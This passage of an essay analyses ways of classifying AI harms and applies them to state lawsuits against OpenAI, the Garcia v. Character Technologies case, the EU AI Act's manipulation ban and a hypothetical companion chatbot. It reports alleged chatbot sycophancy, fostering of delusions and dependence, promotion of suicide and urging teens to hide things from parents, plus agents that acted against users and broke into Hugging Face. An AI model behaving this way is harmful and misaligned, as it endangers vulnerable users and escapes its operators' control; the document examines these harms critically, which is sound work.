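Researchers and governments already classify AI risks, usually to decide what to do about them, but few use Wood's terms. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the usual scheme, which divides risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for example to fake a video. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. This scheme leads people to look at a malicious person's motives and access when they think about misuse, and at an engineer's skill and caution when they think about accidents.

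Zwetsloot and Dafoe added the category of structural risk for situations where changing any one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Its schedules interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilize its army had to do so quickly and completely. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended, but some historians think they contributed to the war's outbreak and scale.

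Structural pressures can also contribute to an apparent accident. An Uber self-driving car involved in a fatal crash in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were trying to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

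The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, uses similar headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks include disruption to jobs and threats to human autonomy, such as emotional dependence on AI companions.

The three schemes can classify the same harm differently. Suppose a woman comes to rely on ChatGPT for comfort and gradually stops seeing her friends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would class this as an accident, because OpenAI regards emotional reliance as a fault. The International AI Safety Report would class it as a systemic risk, and Wood would call it generative harm. If she instead used a companion app whose maker wanted her to become attached, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would no longer class the harm as an accident. It would be structural if competition pushed every maker towards the same design, but if her app's maker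 could have prevented it alone, it would not fit any of their three categories well. The harm would still be generative, because she would have lost her friends in the same way.

Wood's distinction therefore explains how the harm reached her, which the other schemes can leave out. But it would not have led anyone to ask why Uber's engineers turned off the brake. It is also of limited use for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, in which AI helps one country track another's missiles, and the second country feels pressure to strike first in a crisis. One could call this generative, because the technology changed what a government was inclined to do. The remedy would still have to be an agreement between governments, since calming one would leave the others under the same pressure.

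None of these labels determines who is to blame. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places harm from negligence between accident and misuse. Another, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing.

### Blaming the user or the maker

One could still use the distinction to assign blame, holding users responsible for instrumental harm and makers responsible for generative harm. Someone who uses a tool to hurt another person chose to do it, and the maker sold him something with plenty of honest uses. When a product harms someone who is using it normally, she has done nothing wrong, and the maker was in a much better position to discover the danger. Blaming users for instrumental harm appeals to anyone who accepts the neutrality thesis, and blaming makers for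 generative harm resembles how most people already think about faulty appliances.

A maker shares responsibility for instrumental harm when it can foresee the misuse. A company that receives thousands of requests to undress women in photographs, and leaves the feature switched on, knows that some customers will keep using it this way. Blaming the company does not make those customers less guilty. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just said whom he will stab is also to blame, but the man is no less guilty.

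Users bear some responsibility for generative harm when they know the risk and accept it. For example, an adult student bears some responsibility for failing an exam if she had read that chatbots can weaken learning but still had one do all her algebra so she could go out. A 13-year-old who had heard nothing about the risk would bear much less. A maker is not to blame for a danger it had no way to know about.

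People may overlook makers' choices because they cannot see them. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans fictional scenarios based on real incidents. Most knew about failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as false statements, but they were often unaware of failures caused by design and release decisions, such as how developers collect data. Many thought users and the public should help address the risks, along with governments and companies. Sharing responsibility this way is reasonable, but people cannot hold a company responsible for a choice they do not know it made.

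### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not.

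Eight states suing OpenAI allege, among other things, that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). If a user already intended the attack, this is instrumental harm.

Other allegations concern effects on users, which would be generative harms if the allegations are true. Bernard and Hendrix list encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice, and damaging critical thinking. They say the states treat flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, friends or the authorities.

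The allegations about suicide involve both kinds of harm. The states allege that ChatGPT promoted suicide, assisted with it and failed to discourage it. Promotion could give a user an aim he did not have before, while assistance serves an aim he already has. The third allegation is that the product lacked a protection it should have had. If a court found only one of these in a particular case, what OpenAI needed to change would depend on which one.

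The suits also cover agents that acted against their users' intentions, including those that broke into Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. That claim concerns the company's own conduct, so it does not depend on how a chatbot affects anyone.

Much of this variety has limited bearing on the main charge, because a false statement that a product is safe is misleading whether the danger comes from would-be killers or from flattery. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) lists alongside two laws on consumer protection and deceptive trade. A claim under the design act depends more directly on what the product does to a child.

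OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It said that no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Fortune reports that OpenAI said of the agents that it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. Fortune also notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

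OpenAI has made a more specific argument in a private lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

This argument works better for claims about assistance than for claims about effects on users. Whether a company should have stopped a particular attacker depends partly on what it could tell about him. But a company can know that flattery makes some users more dependent without knowing which users. The states say that the risks to teenagers and the public were foreseeable, so they need evidence of what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's general tendencies. Investigators may already be getting the relevant records.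 Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that a coalition of 42 states demanded documents in June on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged.

More states have sued since October. California called OpenAI a public nuisance and accused it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general said no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit. The complaint alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm parents' consent, and that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

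### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In an earlier case, a court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants argued, among other things, that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution.

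In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. The chatbot's tendency to declare love is harder to classify, because the company builds the tendency but users encounter it only as words.

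The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death. By then Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Kentucky has since brought its own complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes it as the first state action against an AI chatbot and reports that it also concerns human-like design and weak safeguards for minors.

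### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to prohibiting a type of generative harm. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

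The harm may fall on the person the system manipulates or on someone else, so the ban covers generative harm in the broader sense, in which a technology changes one person who then hurts another. It applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or its effect, so a company cannot escape it merely by showing that it never wanted to do so. The American suits, by contrast, depend mainly on what OpenAI told its customers.

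The ban is still narrow. A landlords' association that used false figures to talk tenants out of a rent limit might well break it. A chatbot that does a student's algebra does not, because nobody manipulates her, even though she loses a skill. Flattery is a doubtful case, since a company could say it trained its chatbot to be pleasant and not to manipulate. Courts would also have to establish what the person would otherwise have decided, which is also why zemiosis is hard to prove.

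### Novels, games and chatbots

Voinea and colleagues propose a more general test of responsibility. Someone is morally responsible for a harm that her actions or creations contribute to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. They apply this test to novelists, game developers and AI companies.

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides reportedly increased among young men, apparently influenced by the hero's suicide. Goethe had chosen every word of the novel, but he could not watch people read it or change the copies they had bought. Makers of online games can, to some extent, watch people play and change the game they are playing. Riot Games, for example, used data on players' behaviour in *League of Legends* to identify abuse and intervene automatically.

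An AI company has less control over content than a game developer, because each user helps write the conversation. Voinea and colleagues argue that the company is no less responsible, because it can watch for patterns across conversations and change the chatbot for everyone at any time. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, the company reduced their capacity for erotic role play, which it could do without predicting what any one chatbot would write next.

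They also argue that companies make some of these harms more likely by blurring the line between fiction and life. A novel has chapters and an end, whereas a companion is available all day in what looks like an ordinary messaging app. It remembers earlier conversations and may tell a user that it missed her yesterday. Users who start out playing make-believe can then find it harder to remember that they are playing.

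The argument is persuasive about categories of harm, but more monitoring could also harm users, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies' staff reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Automated monitoring reduces the number of human readers, but Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that it often misinterprets sarcasm and context.

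Reminding users that the chatbot is fictional, as Voinea and colleagues recommend, may help someone who has become absorbed in a story. But it would probably have done little for Jaswant Singh Chail, who asked his chatbot about its programming and still believed he was talking to an angel. Voinea and colleagues think the company may have to withdraw the product if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them.

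Foreseeability and control are better guides to blame than the distinction between instrumental and generative harm, because they apply to both. But the distinction helps identify what a company should have foreseen. It should have foreseen that some people with harmful aims would find its product useful (instrumental harm), and how months of ordinary use would affect people without such aims (generative harm). A company can prepare thoroughly for the first kind of harm without ever investigating the second.

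### One companion, three users

Suppose three people use a company's companion chatbot. A man who wants to frighten his former partner asks it to help him write threats. A lonely woman talks to it for two hours every evening and has stopped phoning her sister. A 16-year-old boy told it about a quarrel at school and, after months of sympathetic replies, is convinced that his classmates are plotting against him.

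| Measure | The man | The woman | The boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help with threats | Stops this use, though he may turn to another tool | No effect, since she never asks for such help | No effect unless he starts planning revenge |
| Close accounts that break the rules | Removes him until he opens a new one | No effect, since she breaks no rules | No effect unless he starts planning revenge |
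| Make replies less flattering by default | May make him feel less justified | May make other people seem less disappointing by comparison | Could weaken the suspicion before it hardens |
| Suggest breaks and stop sending "I missed you" messages | Little effect | Could leave time for her sister | Could reduce the hours he spends on the suspicion |
| Check ages and alert parents | No effect | No effect | Could bring in an adult, if the alert covers this kind of conversation |

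Refusals and account closures are designed for people like the man. They depend on someone making a harmful request or breaking a rule, and the woman never does either. The boy might eventually, but by then the chatbot would have helped to form the aim it was refusing to help with. Default settings matter more for the woman and the boy because they apply from the first evening, before anything has gone wrong, and most people never change them.

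Some measures reduce one kind of harm but increase the other. Suppose the man learns not to mention threats. On Monday he asks how to find out where someone works, and two weeks later he asks when a certain car park is empty. Neither question looks dangerous alone, so the company gives the companion a memory of several months and trains it to notice such patterns. It now refuses him more often, which reduces instrumental harm. But the same memory lets it ask the woman about her bad knee and recall what she said at Christmas. This increases generative harm, because the companion feels more like a friend and is harder to leave. Voinea and colleagues recommend limiting memory for this reason.

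The company could avoid part of this conflict by giving the long memory to a separate safety system that looks for threats and never influences the companion's tone. The woman's companion would then draw on her past no more than before. But she would still have to accept a machine reading months of her private conversations to catch someone else.

To learn whether any of these changes helps people like the woman and the boy, the company would have to measure their effects over months, which it is much better placed to do than outside researchers. Suppose the app has a million weekly users, and 0.07 per cent of them show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. If the company randomly gave half of all users a less flattering version that lowered the rate by a fifth, it would expect about 350 such users a week with the old version and 280 with the new one. Chance alone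 would rarely produce a gap of more than about 50, so the company could detect the improvement within a week.

The result could mislead, because people might only have stopped telling the less flattering version about their delusions. To check, the company would have to follow up with some of them outside the app, with their consent. It would also need to decide in advance when to end the experiment, so that it doesn't knowingly leave half a million people with a version that has proved more harmful.

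Even a company with good evidence might hesitate to act on it unless its rivals did too, because users tend to prefer flattery and might leave a franker companion for a rival. This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. OpenAI's request for industry-wide policies therefore has some merit, even though it also suits a company that is defending itself in court. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for its users. Such an order would not bind other makers of companion apps, because the states are suing only OpenAI.
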